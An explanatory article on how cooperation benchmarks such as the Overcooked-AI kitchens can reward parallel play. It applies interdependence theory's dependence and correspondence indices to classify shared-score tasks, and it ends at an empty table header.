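# Measuring Interdependence in Human-AI Cooperation Benchmarks

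## Cooperation benchmarks and the problem of parallel play

A cooperation benchmark is a standard task, with fixed rules and scoring, that researchers use to compare how well AI systems work with a partner. The partner may be another AI system, a program that imitates human play, or a person. Many of these tasks are games, such as small simulated kitchens, card games or search-and-rescue missions, because a computer can run a game thousands of times and score each run. In research on human-AI cooperation, the score is usually for the team as a whole. Two partners can earn a good team score by working side by side without making any use of each other, so a high score is weaker evidence of good cooperation than researchers often assume. Whether a benchmark prevents this depends on the details of the task.

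### Agents, scores and partners

An agent is any program or person that observes and acts in the game. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) defines as a mapping from what the agent observes to the probability of each available action. An episode is one play of the game, from the starting position to the last time step. Agents receive rewards during the episode, and reinforcement learning, the usual training method, adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward per episode.

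In a fully cooperative game, all partners receive the same reward, a shared score, whoever earned it. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the expected value of this score as J(π), where π stands for the policies of the whole team. Later rewards may count for slightly less than earlier ones. J scores the team as a whole and has no separate term for either member's contribution.

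In self-play an agent plays with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. Cross-play puts together agents that different people wrote or that trained apart. Suppose A = (A₁, A₂) and B = (B₁, B₂) are two teams that trained separately, where the subscript marks the first or second player. Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score as the average over the two mixed teams:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

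The loss from playing with a stranger is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. Researchers have reportedly measured this mostly by training one program several times from different random starting points and pairing the resulting programs.

Agents trained together can lose almost all of their score when paired with strangers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without conferring. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and always scores 1, but the choice is arbitrary, and another pair settles on a different lever. Strangers who choose at random among the nine can expect about 0.11 points, so they do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that both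 can single out.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner never met in training. Hu and colleagues use the term strictly, for a setting where independent designers agree only on a learning rule and their agents then meet once, with no time to learn about each other. Researchers who study human-AI teams use it more loosely, for cooperation with any unfamiliar partner, including people. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes zero-shot coordination as "a key benchmark for human-AI coordination".

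### The Overcooked-AI kitchen

Much of this work uses Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) because they found that existing environments did not make coordination hard enough. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They must place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup served gives both cooks 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion or set it down on a counter. A cook can hold one object at a time. If both try to step onto the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*,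 2024). A standard episode lasts 400 steps, which took 80 seconds in a study with human players.

Carroll and colleagues drew five kitchens, and each poses a different problem.

| Kitchen | Floor plan | What the two cooks can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | Either cook can make a whole soup; the difficulty is to avoid collisions |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate halves with the pots between them | Either cook can make a whole soup, but one is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver |
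| Coordination Ring | A narrow ring around a central counter | Either cook can make a whole soup; both travel between opposite corners and can block each other |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes on one side, pots and serving point on the other | Neither cook can serve a soup alone, so everything must cross the counter |
| Counter Circuit | A long loop around a central counter | Either cook can carry onions around the loop, or one can pass them over the counter to the other |

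All five remain in use. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette et al. (2025) tested their agents on the full set. McDonald and Gonzalez also tested theirs on all five.

Carroll and colleagues measured the total reward over 400 steps as "a proxy for coordination ability", reasoning that good coordination is essential to high returns in this game. This reasoning holds in Forced Coordination, where a cook who gets no help from the other side serves nothing. It is weaker in the other four kitchens, as an appendix to the same paper shows. To clean their recordings of human pairs, Carroll and colleagues discarded games whose reward fell roughly below what one person could achieve alone, which they put at 220 points for Cramped Room, 280 for Asymmetric Advantages, 150 for Coordination Ring and 180 for Counter Circuit, in games of about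 1,200 steps. (They also list 160 for Forced Coordination, which cannot be a solo score in the ordinary sense.) A person with an idle partner in Counter Circuit could therefore serve about nine soups in 1,200 steps, or about three in a standard 400-step episode.

### Same score, different play

A pair's total score in Counter Circuit does not show how much the cooks relied on each other. Suppose a pair scores 120 points by serving six soups, which take eighteen onions. Each cook might make three soups alone, carrying nine onions around the loop and fetching the dishes. Or the first cook might stay near the onions and put all eighteen on the central counter, while the second picks them up, fills the pots and serves. Without the first cook, the score would still have been about 60 if the cooks had been working separately, but zero if they had been passing onions, unless the remaining cook switched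 to fetching them too.

The first pair is engaged in parallel play, where two partners work towards a shared score without using or adapting to each other's actions. Pure parallel play is rare in real kitchens, because even cooks who don't use each other's onions have to get past each other in a corridor. The partners also don't have to contribute equally. In one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent whose training had gone badly let its simulated human partner do most of the hard work, although both received the same team score.

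A score higher than two cooks could reach by working independently would be evidence of passing, because passing onions across the counter saves the long walk. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that the individual strategy can reach a moderate score with any partner but never a top one. Using scores this way requires knowing the maximum independent score for each kitchen. Carroll and colleagues compared their agents with one another, with human pairs and with an agent that had trained with the same partner used in the test, but none of these comparisons establishes that maximum.

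Below the ceiling, the ambiguity arises in practice. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran several published agents in Counter Circuit and counted how often one partner's action enabled the other's and helped reach the goal, as when one cook set down an onion and the other put it into a soup. In self-play, agents trained with two methods, COLE and HSP, both scored 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 such cases and the HSP pair 1.82. A pair trained with a third method, FCP, scored 60 with none. Because each agent was paired with a copy of itself, an unfamiliar partner cannot explain the low counts. Biswas and colleagues also found low counts with human partners.

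Training on a shared score can lead agents into parallel play. An onion left on the counter adds nothing to the score until a partner has learned to pick it up, and a partner has little reason to learn this while the counter is empty. Biswas and colleagues attribute the low counts to this kind of problem. When several strategies work, agents rarely explore the joint ones during training and settle on those that succeed alone. Working alone is not necessarily a bad policy for an agent about to meet an unfamiliar partner. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call the individual strategy conservative, since passing onions to someone who never collects them wastes effort. An agent might sensibly start alone and change once its partner showed signs of joining in, but what it produces alone is not evidence of cooperation.

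Cross-play does not remove the difficulty. If two cooks never affect each other, the team score is the sum of what each earns separately: J(X, Y) = f(X) + g(Y). The cross-play score is then half the sum of f(A₁), g(B₂), f(B₁) and g(A₂). The average of the two self-play scores is half the sum of the same four terms, so the gap is zero. Wolski and colleagues read a small gap as a sign that agents coordinate as well with unseen partners as with familiar ones. That is correct for the lever game, where neither player's choice is worth anything without the other's, but in a kitchen that permits parallel play, agents that ignore their partners will also show a small gap.

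### Dependence between actions and between outcomes

Organisation theorists had terms for such differences long before AI benchmarks existed. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James Thompson distinguished three ways in which the parts of an organisation can depend on one another. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) reprint his definitions and examples in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*.

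- **Pooled interdependence:** each part makes a separate contribution to the whole. A firm's Tuscaloosa and Oshkosh branches may never deal with each other, yet the failure of either can endanger the firm that supports both.
- **Sequential interdependence:** one part's output is another's input. A plant in Keokuk makes components that a plant in Tucumcari assembles, so Keokuk must act first.
- **Reciprocal interdependence:** the outputs of each part become inputs for the other. An airline's operations and maintenance units stand in this relation, since flying wears out the aircraft that maintenance then returns to service.

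Two cooks who each make whole soups are like the two branches. If one passes onions to the other to cook, their interdependence is sequential. It becomes reciprocal if the second cook also passes finished soups back across the counter for the first to serve.

It is less clear whether the pooled form counts as interdependence. Thompson included it, but Biswas and colleagues do not. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, a review of environments for studying such teams, give the example of call-centre workers and see little or no interdependence among them. Distinguishing dependence between actions from dependence between outcomes largely resolves the disagreement.

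Raveendran and colleagues distinguish interdependence between tasks from interdependence between goals or rewards. Under the definition they adopt, two tasks are interdependent if the value of performing each depends on whether someone performs the other. Placing an onion on the counter meets this condition because it is worth something only if the other cook picks the onion up. Making a whole soup does not, because it earns 20 points whatever happens at the other pot. Two workers can share a goal whether or not they work together, and one worker's pay can depend on a colleague whose job is unrelated to theirs. Tasks can also be interdependent when pay is not. Raveendran and colleagues give the example of Adam Smith's pin factory, where two workers make different parts of the same pin but the owner could pay each by the piece for their own output.

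In the broad sense, partners are interdependent when each one's outcomes depend on what the other does. Every game in which both partners can add to a shared score has this interdependence, because the designer wrote it into the reward rule. Cooks in parallel play have it too, because each gains 20 points whenever the other serves a soup, but their actions don't depend on each other. Dependence between actions comes from the layout of the kitchen and from how the cooks choose to play. A designer can change one kind of dependence and leave the other alone. McDonald and Gonzalez, for instance, changed what the agents had at stake in the same five kitchens by adding private rewards or penalties in training for the agent that delivered the soup, filled the pot or plated the dish. They kept the rule that both agents earn a point for every delivery.

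Thompson's three forms of interdependence describe how work flows. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, object that the forms make at best an ordinal scale, so they can't show whether three pooled dependencies amount to more or less than one reciprocal dependency, a question earlier critics had raised. The forms also can't show whether two parties who depend on each other want the same thing. To address both problems, Victor and Blackburn turned to interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that starts from a table of what each party receives for every pair of choices.

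## How interdependence theory classifies social situations

The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed interdependence theory in 1959 and extended it in 1978. They wanted to describe situations, rather than the people in them, by how far each person's results depend on the other and whether what suits one also suits the other. *Interpersonal Situations* (2003), a chapter that Kelley wrote with five later colleagues, uses "interdependence" in the broad sense, for dependence between outcomes. Outcomes can be points, money, enjoyment, effort or annoyance. Expressing them as numbers meets both of Victor and Blackburn's objections to Thompson's forms, because an analyst can then calculate how much the two parties depend on each other and, separately, how well their interests agree.

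### Splitting a table into three kinds of control

The theory starts from the outcome matrix, which game theorists call the normal form of a game. In the simplest version, two people each choose between two options, so there are four possible results. In the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known example, each player decides whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version below, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first number in each cell goes to the player.

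| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the partner, so if both follow their own interest, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

Three comparisons among the player's four numbers separate the effects of the player's own choice, the partner's choice and the combination.

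| Kind of control | Comparison | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor control | Player cooperates, minus player defects | (3 + 0)/2 − (5 + 1)/2 | −1.5 |
| Partner control | Partner cooperates, minus partner defects | (3 + 5)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 | +3.5 |
| Joint control | Both choose alike, minus they choose differently | (3 + 1)/2 − (0 + 5)/2 | −0.5 |

Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1.5 points on average, while the partner's cooperation raises it by 3.5. The player also gets half a point less on average when the two choices match. Each of the player's payoffs in the table equals the average payoff of 2.25 plus or minus half of each of these three effects. For example, mutual cooperation gives the player 2.25 − 0.75 + 1.75 − 0.25 = 3 points.

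Kelley and Thibaut adapted this method from analysis of variance, a statistical technique for dividing the variation in a set of numbers among its sources. They called the three parts reflexive control, fate control and behaviour control, and Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, keeps those names. Later work calls them actor, partner and joint control. According to *Exploring the Geography of the Outcome Patterns* (2003), another chapter from Kelley's group, every possible two-by-two pattern is a mixture of the three. Joint control is corresponding when the same combinations suit both people, and conflicting when one person gains from matching choices and the other gains from mismatched ones.

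Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, programmed the procedure into a simulated robot. In their scenario, a person steers one robot to rescue the victims of a chemical accident while an autonomous robot cleans up the spill, though each can choose either job. With five hazards and two victims, if the jobs are independent, the autonomous robot gets 5 for cleaning and 1 for rescuing, whatever the person does. Its actor control has a size of 4, and its partner and joint control are zero. If the victims need cleaning before anyone can rescue them, neither side gets anything unless both choose the same job. The autonomous robot then gets 5 when both clean, 1 when both rescue and 0 otherwise. Joint control becomes its largest effect, with a size of 3, while actor and partner control each have a size of 2.

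### Dependence and correspondence as numbers

Two formulas summarise these effects. Wagner and Arkin print both and credit them to Kelley and Thibaut's 1978 book. They write BC for actor control, PC for partner control and JC for joint control. With the partners numbered 1 and 2, the dependence of partner 1 is:

Dependence₁ = (PC₁² + JC₁²) / (BC₁² + PC₁² + JC₁²)

This is the share of the variation in a person's outcomes that involves the other's choice, either alone or in combination with their own. It runs from 0 for full independence to 1 for full dependence, and each partner has a separate value. Correspondence has one value for the pair:

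Correspondence = 2(BC₁PC₂ + BC₂PC₁ + JC₁JC₂) / (BC₁² + PC₁² + JC₁² + BC₂² + PC₂² + JC₂²)

BC₁PC₂ is the effect of partner 1's choice on partner 1 multiplied by its effect on partner 2. It is positive if the choice helps or harms both partners, and negative if it helps one at the other's expense. BC₂PC₁ is the same product for partner 2's choice, and JC₁JC₂ compares how the combination of their choices affects each partner. The result ranges from −1 for full conflict to +1 for full agreement.

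In the prisoner's dilemma, the squared effects are 2.25, 12.25 and 0.25. Dependence is 12.5/14.75, or about 0.85, for each player. Correspondence is 2(−5.25 − 5.25 + 0.25)/29.5 = −20.5/29.5, or about −0.69. The players depend heavily on each other and their interests mostly conflict, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Borden notes that the correspondence index resembles a correlation coefficient. In a symmetric game like this one, it equals the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the four cells.

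Dependence alone would not distinguish a situation that requires teamwork from one where each side is tempted to exploit the other. In the version of the chemical accident where both sides must choose the same job, the autonomous robot's dependence is about 0.76, not far below that of a player in the prisoner's dilemma. But correspondence is about +0.70, because both sides gain only by agreeing on a job and both do best when that job is cleaning.

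Wagner and Arkin add two further indices that are not part of Kelley and Thibaut's theory in that form. The index for the basis of control runs from −1, where people influence each other through exchange, to +1, where they do so through coordination. The symmetry index shows which partner depends more on the other, with 0 for equal dependence.

They then tested whether this information helps a robot choose. One version of the autonomous robot always took the option with the highest payoff for itself. The other analysed the matrix first and, when dependence and correspondence were both high, chose the option with the best joint outcome. Over thirty trials with independent jobs, the two versions did equally well. When both sides had to choose the same job, the pair completed 12 of a possible 30 rescues and clean-ups with the self-interested robot, and 22 with the one that analysed the matrix.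 Both robots had a correct matrix, and Wagner steered the human-operated robot by a fixed rule. The gain therefore came from knowing the structure of the situation, and the experiment did not test whether a robot could discover it. The result is still a useful warning for benchmark designers, because trials with only independent jobs would have shown no difference between a robot that took its partner into account and one that did not.

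The indices also depend on which options the analyst puts in the table. Borden compares two examples that Kelley used with couples. In the first, each partner either cleans the flat or does something else. If both do something else, nobody cleans and they spend the time apart. In the second, each partner goes either to the film they prefer or to the film the other prefers. If both choose the same film, they spend the evening together. Borden concludes that effects from differently built tables are not equivalent, even when they have the same name. A game with dozens of possible moves gives the analyst many more options to choose from, so a dependence score means little unless the analyst also states which two options it compares.

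Borden also objects that analysis of variance treats the three effects as unrelated, although one person's effects may well correlate across activities. This is a problem for anyone who averages survey ratings over many activities, but not for a single table of game payoffs, where simple arithmetic separates the effects.

### Six dimensions and an atlas of situations

Kelley and Thibaut's 1978 book distinguished four dimensions along which situations differ, and Kelley's group added two more in 2003. Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018) give each of the six dimensions a short name in *How Do People Think About Interdependence?*

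| Dimension | What varies | A situation high on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | How far each person's outcomes depend on what both people do | Two rescuers lift a victim too heavy for either |
| Power | How far one person determines both people's outcomes while the other has no such influence | One person divides a prize and the other must accept |
| Conflict | How far the behaviour that is best for one person is worst for the other | A buyer and a seller haggle over a price |
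| Coordination | How far a person's own behaviour changes what the partner's behaviour does to them | Two drivers meet on a narrow road and must pass on opposite sides |
| Future interdependence | How far behaviour now affects later behaviour and outcomes | Two colleagues try out a partnership on a small project |
| Information certainty | How well people know what the other wants and how their actions affect each other | Two old friends plan a holiday |

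An analyst can read the four original dimensions from the payoff matrix. Mutual dependence is high when both partners have high dependence scores, and power is the inequality between those scores. Conflict is high when correspondence is low. The fourth dimension runs from coordination, where joint control is larger than partner control, to exchange, where partner control is larger. In pure exchange, a partner's help is worth the same whatever the recipient does, as when neighbours water each other's plants. The prisoner's dilemma is close to exchange, with 3.5 for partner control and 0.5 for joint control. The lever game from the previous section, where only matching choices score, is close to pure coordination. The two later dimensions require information beyond a single matrix. Future interdependence concerns the situations that follow, and information certainty concerns how much of the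 matrix the partners know.

The 2003 book *An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* uses these ideas to map 21 situations, with a chapter for each. *Introduction to the Entries for the Situations* (Kelley, Holmes and colleagues, 2003) explains that each entry begins with everyday examples, then analyses the situation by its kinds of control and compares it with neighbouring situations on the map. One entry is the prisoner's dilemma. Another is Chicken, where each person wants the other to give way and both fare worst if neither does. In Hero, two people want to do something together but prefer different activities, so one has to give up a preference. Other entries cover situations that unfold over time, involve more than two people or leave someone without enough information. The Atlas covers only a selection of situations and discusses what it may have missed.

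### What people can report about their interdependence

People rarely see a payoff table in daily life, and a person who plays alongside an AI agent may not see one either. Researchers therefore have to ask the person how they understood the situation. Gerpott and colleagues examined whether people's answers follow the six dimensions.

Gerpott and colleagues wrote 242 statements about interdependence and reduced them to 72 with help from ten scholars who knew the theory. About 600 people, in two online samples, then described a recent situation involving someone else and rated how well each statement fitted it. The statements about coordination did not work as intended. People who agreed that a situation required coordination should have disagreed that it did not, but the two kinds of statement correlated positively (0.24 and 0.34). The answers also overlapped with those about mutual dependence,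 and even the experts had difficulty recognising which statements concerned coordination, so Gerpott and colleagues dropped that dimension. After two more samples of about 300 people each, they settled on the Situational Interdependence Scale, which has six items for each of the remaining five dimensions. A ten-item version followed.

People used the five dimensions fairly reliably. In one study, 514 participants each described a situation that was either low or high on one dimension. For every dimension, the low and high groups differed by more than two standard deviations on the matching part of the scale. Six trained raters who read only the descriptions largely agreed with the participants. Their ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.66 to 0.81 among descriptions written to be low or high on the dimension being rated, and at 0.29 to 0.61 across all 514 descriptions. The dimensions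 overlap in daily life. In one sample, ratings of mutual dependence and future interdependence correlated at 0.72, presumably because people mostly depend on those they will meet again. In a one-off game between strangers, the correlation was 0.20.

The failure with coordination is weaker evidence than it may seem. The original statements about power failed in the same way, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.38 where Gerpott and colleagues had expected negative ones. They then replaced agreement ratings with direct questions, such as who had the most impact on what happened, and the correlation became −0.81. They did not try a similar change with coordination. They also suggest that people may sense coordination, for instance from a partner's mimicry or synchronised movements, without being able to report it.

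Even so, researchers should not rely on human teammates' questionnaire answers to detect coordination. A participant can probably say whether the result depended on both partners, who had more influence and whether their aims clashed. But agreeing with the statement "We need each other to get our best outcome in this situation" does not show whether the partners adjusted to each other or simply did each other separate favours. To determine that, researchers need a record of what the partners did.

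Gerpott and colleagues asked 330 Dutch adults to rate two different situations about twelve days apart. Roughly half of the reliable variation in ratings of mutual dependence reflected stable differences between people rather than differences between the situations, compared with only about 14 per cent for power. An experimenter testing which of two tasks creates more dependence would therefore do better to give both tasks to the same participants.

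In a further study, Gerpott and colleagues compared people's ratings of two games with the games' known payoffs. They gave 280 people 100 lottery tickets each and let them pass any number to another person, who would receive double. Only the participant could give in the dictator game, while both people could give in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. On five-point scales, participants rated the prisoner's dilemma higher than the dictator game in mutual dependence (4.32 versus 3.64) and lower in conflict (2.66 versus 3.25). They rated power as almost equal in the prisoner's dilemma, but rated themselves as having most of it in the dictator game.

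Gerpott and colleagues had predicted the difference in conflict, since they regard the dictator game as more conflicting. Kelley and Thibaut's formula does not support this, because correspondence is −0.8 in both games if each giver passes on either everything or nothing. Participants may have rated the dictator game as more conflicting because a dictator can only lose by giving, whereas mutual giving in the prisoner's dilemma leaves both players better off. A conflict rating is not a substitute for calculating correspondence from the payoffs.

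The ratings explained 32 per cent of the variation in how much people gave, while the type of game explained 9 per cent. But participants filled in the scale after deciding, so some may have described the situation in a way that justified their choice.

None of this work involved an AI partner. Several statements in the scale refer to what "the other" wants or to the other's outcomes, so participants playing with an AI agent would have to decide whether it has wants or outcomes. Researchers would need to address this in the instructions, perhaps by telling participants to treat the agent's score as its outcome, and then check that the answers still separate into five dimensions.

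### The given situation and the one people act on

According to Wagner and Arkin, critics have objected that interdependence theory leaves out non-economic motives such as altruism and assumes that people rationally pursue the best outcome for themselves. Kelley replied in 1979 that a person's outcomes can include non-economic satisfactions, and that the theory does not assume that people are rational or maximise their outcomes.

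His reply relies on the 1978 book's distinction between the given matrix and the effective matrix. The given matrix contains the outcomes that follow from the environment and from each person's own needs and skills. People then weigh wider concerns, such as the partner's welfare or the future of the relationship, and this produces the effective matrix, which guides what they do. Kelley and Thibaut called this change a transformation. Borden, drawing on their work, lists four transformations in which a person takes account of the partner's outcomes. They change the value that the player places on each result in the prisoner's dilemma above as follows.

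| The player's aim | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the player defects | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest own outcome (no transformation) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| Highest outcome for the partner | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Highest joint outcome | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Largest lead over the partner | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | Defect |
| Smallest difference | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | Choose as the partner does |

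If both players aim for the highest joint outcome, correspondence rises from −0.69 to +1 and the dilemma disappears. Cooperation becomes the better choice, whatever the partner does, once a player counts each of the partner's points as more than two-thirds of one of their own. A player who wants the smallest difference between the two players' points faces a coordination problem, because all that matters is whether the two choices match. A designer who gives both partners the total of their points builds the joint transformation into the rules, which removes the conflict before anyone plays.

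People can also transform a situation without revaluing its outcomes. One person can commit to a choice first, which changes the choice the other faces, or the two can take turns over several occasions. Borden illustrates a change in values with an invented couple whose flat needs cleaning. The man would most like his partner to clean it alone, while she would most like them to do it together. The correspondence of their given outcomes is 0.16. When each takes the other's feelings into account, the correspondence rises to 0.61, and cleaning together becomes the best result for both.

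The distinction answers the charge of selfishness, but it makes the theory harder to test. Almost any choice will fit some effective matrix, so inferring the matrix from the choice doesn't explain the choice. The given matrix can be just as hard to observe outside the laboratory. Kelley tried to measure both by asking 96 students to rate events in their relationships, first assuming that the partner had no preferences and then assuming that the partner had clear ones. Borden objects that these are two different given situations, not one situation before and after a transformation. Borden also argues that long-term partners often come to like an activity because they have enjoyed it together, which changes the given outcomes.

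In an experiment with fixed payoffs, researchers know the given matrix and can measure a person's concern for others separately. Gerpott and colleagues did so before their lottery games by asking participants to divide money between themselves and an anonymous person in six hypothetical choices. Those who showed more concern for the other person later saw less conflict in the game and gave away more tickets. The correlation with giving was 0.26, so general concern for others accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in what people gave.

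## Where existing environments fall in the classification

Conflict is one of the six dimensions, and most cooperation benchmarks have none because they give every partner the same score. How much coordination they require depends on the task. The dependence index is a poor measure of required coordination because a shared score raises the index even when partners never affect each other's work.

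### Why a shared score excludes conflict

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, write a shared reward as a single function of the game state and the agents' actions. Suppose two partners each choose between two options, and the team score is their only outcome. Let x be the effect of partner 1's choice on the score, y the effect of partner 2's choice, and z the effect of the combination. Partner 1 receives the team score, so x is partner 1's actor control. Partner 2 receives the same score, so x is also the partner control that partner 1 has over partner 2. In the notation of the previous section, BC₁ = PC₂ = x. By the same reasoning BC₂ = PC₁ = y, and JC₁ = JC₂ = z. The correspondence formula then becomes:

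Correspondence = 2(x² + y² + z²) / 2(x² + y² + z²) = 1

The kitchen layout and the options an analyst compares can change x, y and z, but the three terms always cancel. (If no choice affects the score, the index is undefined.) A benchmark with a shared score therefore cannot test what an agent does when its own gain is its partner's loss.

An environment that always gives both players the same score also cannot reveal an agent's motives. An agent that wants the most points for itself, one that wants the most for its partner and one that wants the highest joint total will all make the same choice. An agent that wants to finish ahead of its partner has no reason to prefer any option, because its lead is always zero.

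A task can be hard even when the players fully share a reward. Carroll and colleagues describe a small game in which an agent picks the branch that could lead to a shared reward of 8, but its partner then chooses poorly and both get 1. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the same kind of mistake would have helped the agent.

The result holds only for points. Correspondence could be lower for someone who dislikes carrying onions back and forth or wants to be the one who serves. The formula is also sensitive to differences in the size of the partners' rewards. If one partner received half as many points as the other, correspondence would fall to 0.8, although both would still rank every outcome in the same order.

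### Four kitchen tasks under a shared score

With conflict excluded, shared-score tasks differ in how the two choices combine. The four tasks below are illustrations, with round-number payoffs that do not come from any published benchmark. In each task, two equally placed cooks each choose between two options, and both receive the team's points.

| Task and options | Both choose the first | One chooses each | Both choose the second | Actor control and partner control (each) | Joint control | Dependence | Joint control's share |
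|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel soups: make a soup or idle | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Both cooks needed: do one's part or idle | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Passing: pass onions or work alone | 60 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.91 | 82% |
| Matching: go to the left or the right hatch | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column gives joint control squared as a share of the sum of the three squared effects. In the passing task, two cooks serve three soups if they work together and one each if they work alone. If only one tries to pass, the onions stay on the counter and the pair earns only the other cook's one soup. In the matching task, the cooks stand on opposite sides of a wall and can exchange food only if both go to the same hatch.

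Parallel soups have a dependence of 0.5 although neither cook makes any use of the other. This follows from the shared score. Partner 1's dependence is (y² + z²)/(x² + y² + z²) and partner 2's is (x² + z²)/(x² + y² + z²), so their average is:

Average dependence = ½ (1 + joint control's share)

The average is never below 0.5. For equally placed cooks, the index gives the same information as joint control's share, on a scale that starts at 0.5.

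The dependence measure can mislead more seriously when the cooks are unequal. Suppose the pair earns 20 points whenever the second cook works, whatever the first cook does. The first cook's dependence is 1, the same as in the matching task, even though joint control is zero and the cooks have nothing to coordinate.

A fixed cut-off does not solve the problem. Wagner and Arkin programmed their robot to treat a situation as highly interdependent when its dependence was at least 0.75. The task that needs both cooks falls below this cut-off, as does parallel soups.

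Joint control also determines whether a cook has to take the partner's choice into account. Picking the first option instead of the second changes the score by x + z if the partner picks the first, and by x − z if the partner picks the second. The cook's better choice depends on the partner's only when joint control is larger than the cook's own actor control. For equally placed cooks, this means that joint control has a share above one third.

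The task that needs both cooks lies exactly on that line. Working is never worse than idling there, so two strangers who each do their part will succeed without adjusting to each other. Either cook could manage the passing task alone, but it demands a lot of coordination because the better option is whichever one the partner has chosen. Whether a task requires two partners therefore doesn't determine how much coordination it demands.

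The share does not show whether joint control is positive or negative, because squaring removes the sign. Suppose there is only one order, worth 20 points, and either cook can fill it. The pair earns 20 unless both idle. Actor and partner control are each 10 and joint control is −10, which gives the same dependence of 0.67 and the same share of 33 per cent as the task that needs both cooks. When the first option is making an effort, joint control is positive if each cook's effort makes the other's more valuable and negative if it makes the other's less valuable. An evaluation that reports only squared effects therefore cannot distinguish a necessary partner from a redundant one.

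Researchers who study unfamiliar partners already measure joint control as the loss in score from playing with a stranger. Suppose the two options in each role are the policies of two separately trained teams, A and B. The cells where both players come from the same team then hold self-play scores, and the mixed cells hold cross-play scores, so joint control equals the drop from self-play to cross-play. The loss is therefore zero for cooks in parallel play and almost total in the lever game.

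### Eleven environments on the six dimensions

In the original Overcooked-AI, both players see the whole kitchen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) is a new version with chance events and unequal information, including tasks in which partners have to settle on a convention during play.

Three card games test what partners can infer about each other. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). Two to five players try to play cards in the correct order. They see one another's cards but not their own, and the rules limit what they may communicate (*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, 2026). Chirra and colleagues ran Yokai, another cooperative card game, with two players and either 9 or 16 cards. In The Mind, players must put down all their cards in ascending order without taking turns or communicating. The two-player version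 in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) has a deck numbered 1 to 100 and ten levels, with one more card per player at each level. If a player puts down a card too early, this counts as an error and the partner's lower cards are played automatically.

Two more environments come from the review by Asiala and colleagues. In Blocks World for Teams, players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order, and each player sees a room's contents only while inside it. In ASIST Saturn+, which runs in the video game *Minecraft*, three people search a collapsed building for victims in two 17-minute missions. The Medic stabilises victims, the Engineer clears rubble and frees trapped teammates, and the Transporter moves victims fastest. Victims with lesser injuries are worth 10 points each. Critically injured victims are worth 50 each, but the Medic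 needs another player's help to wake them.

*τ²-Bench* (2025) tests a customer-service agent with a simulated customer. In its telecom tasks, both have tools. For example, the agent can look up an account, and the customer can switch a phone's airplane mode on or off. The customer has no tools in the other two domains.

For contrast, the table also includes two games without a shared score. One is the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. It is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The other is a simple trust game. The first player has 10 points and can keep them or hand them over. Handing them over triples them to 30, and the second player then either returns half or keeps them all.

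The codes are judgements from the environments' rules, on the following basis.

| Dimension | Basis for the code |
|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | High if a player with an idle partner could earn little or nothing; medium if that player could earn a substantial part of the total |
| Power | High if only one partner can affect the result; medium if the roles give one partner clearly more influence |
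| Conflict | None under a shared score; otherwise high if correspondence is negative |
| Coordination | High if the best choice regularly depends on what the partner does or knows; medium if partners can largely avoid such choices by working separately |
| Future interdependence | How far the effects of a choice reach: no further choice, a later move, one game or several rounds with the same partner |
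| Information certainty | High if both partners know everything relevant; medium if they have private information but can tell each other; low if the rules prevent or restrict this |

The first four codes for the two small games come from their payoffs, and the cut-off for high dependence is Wagner and Arkin's 0.75. Coordination in these games counts as low if joint control is much smaller than partner control.

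| Environment | Mutual dependence | Power | Conflict | Coordination | Future interdependence | Information certainty |
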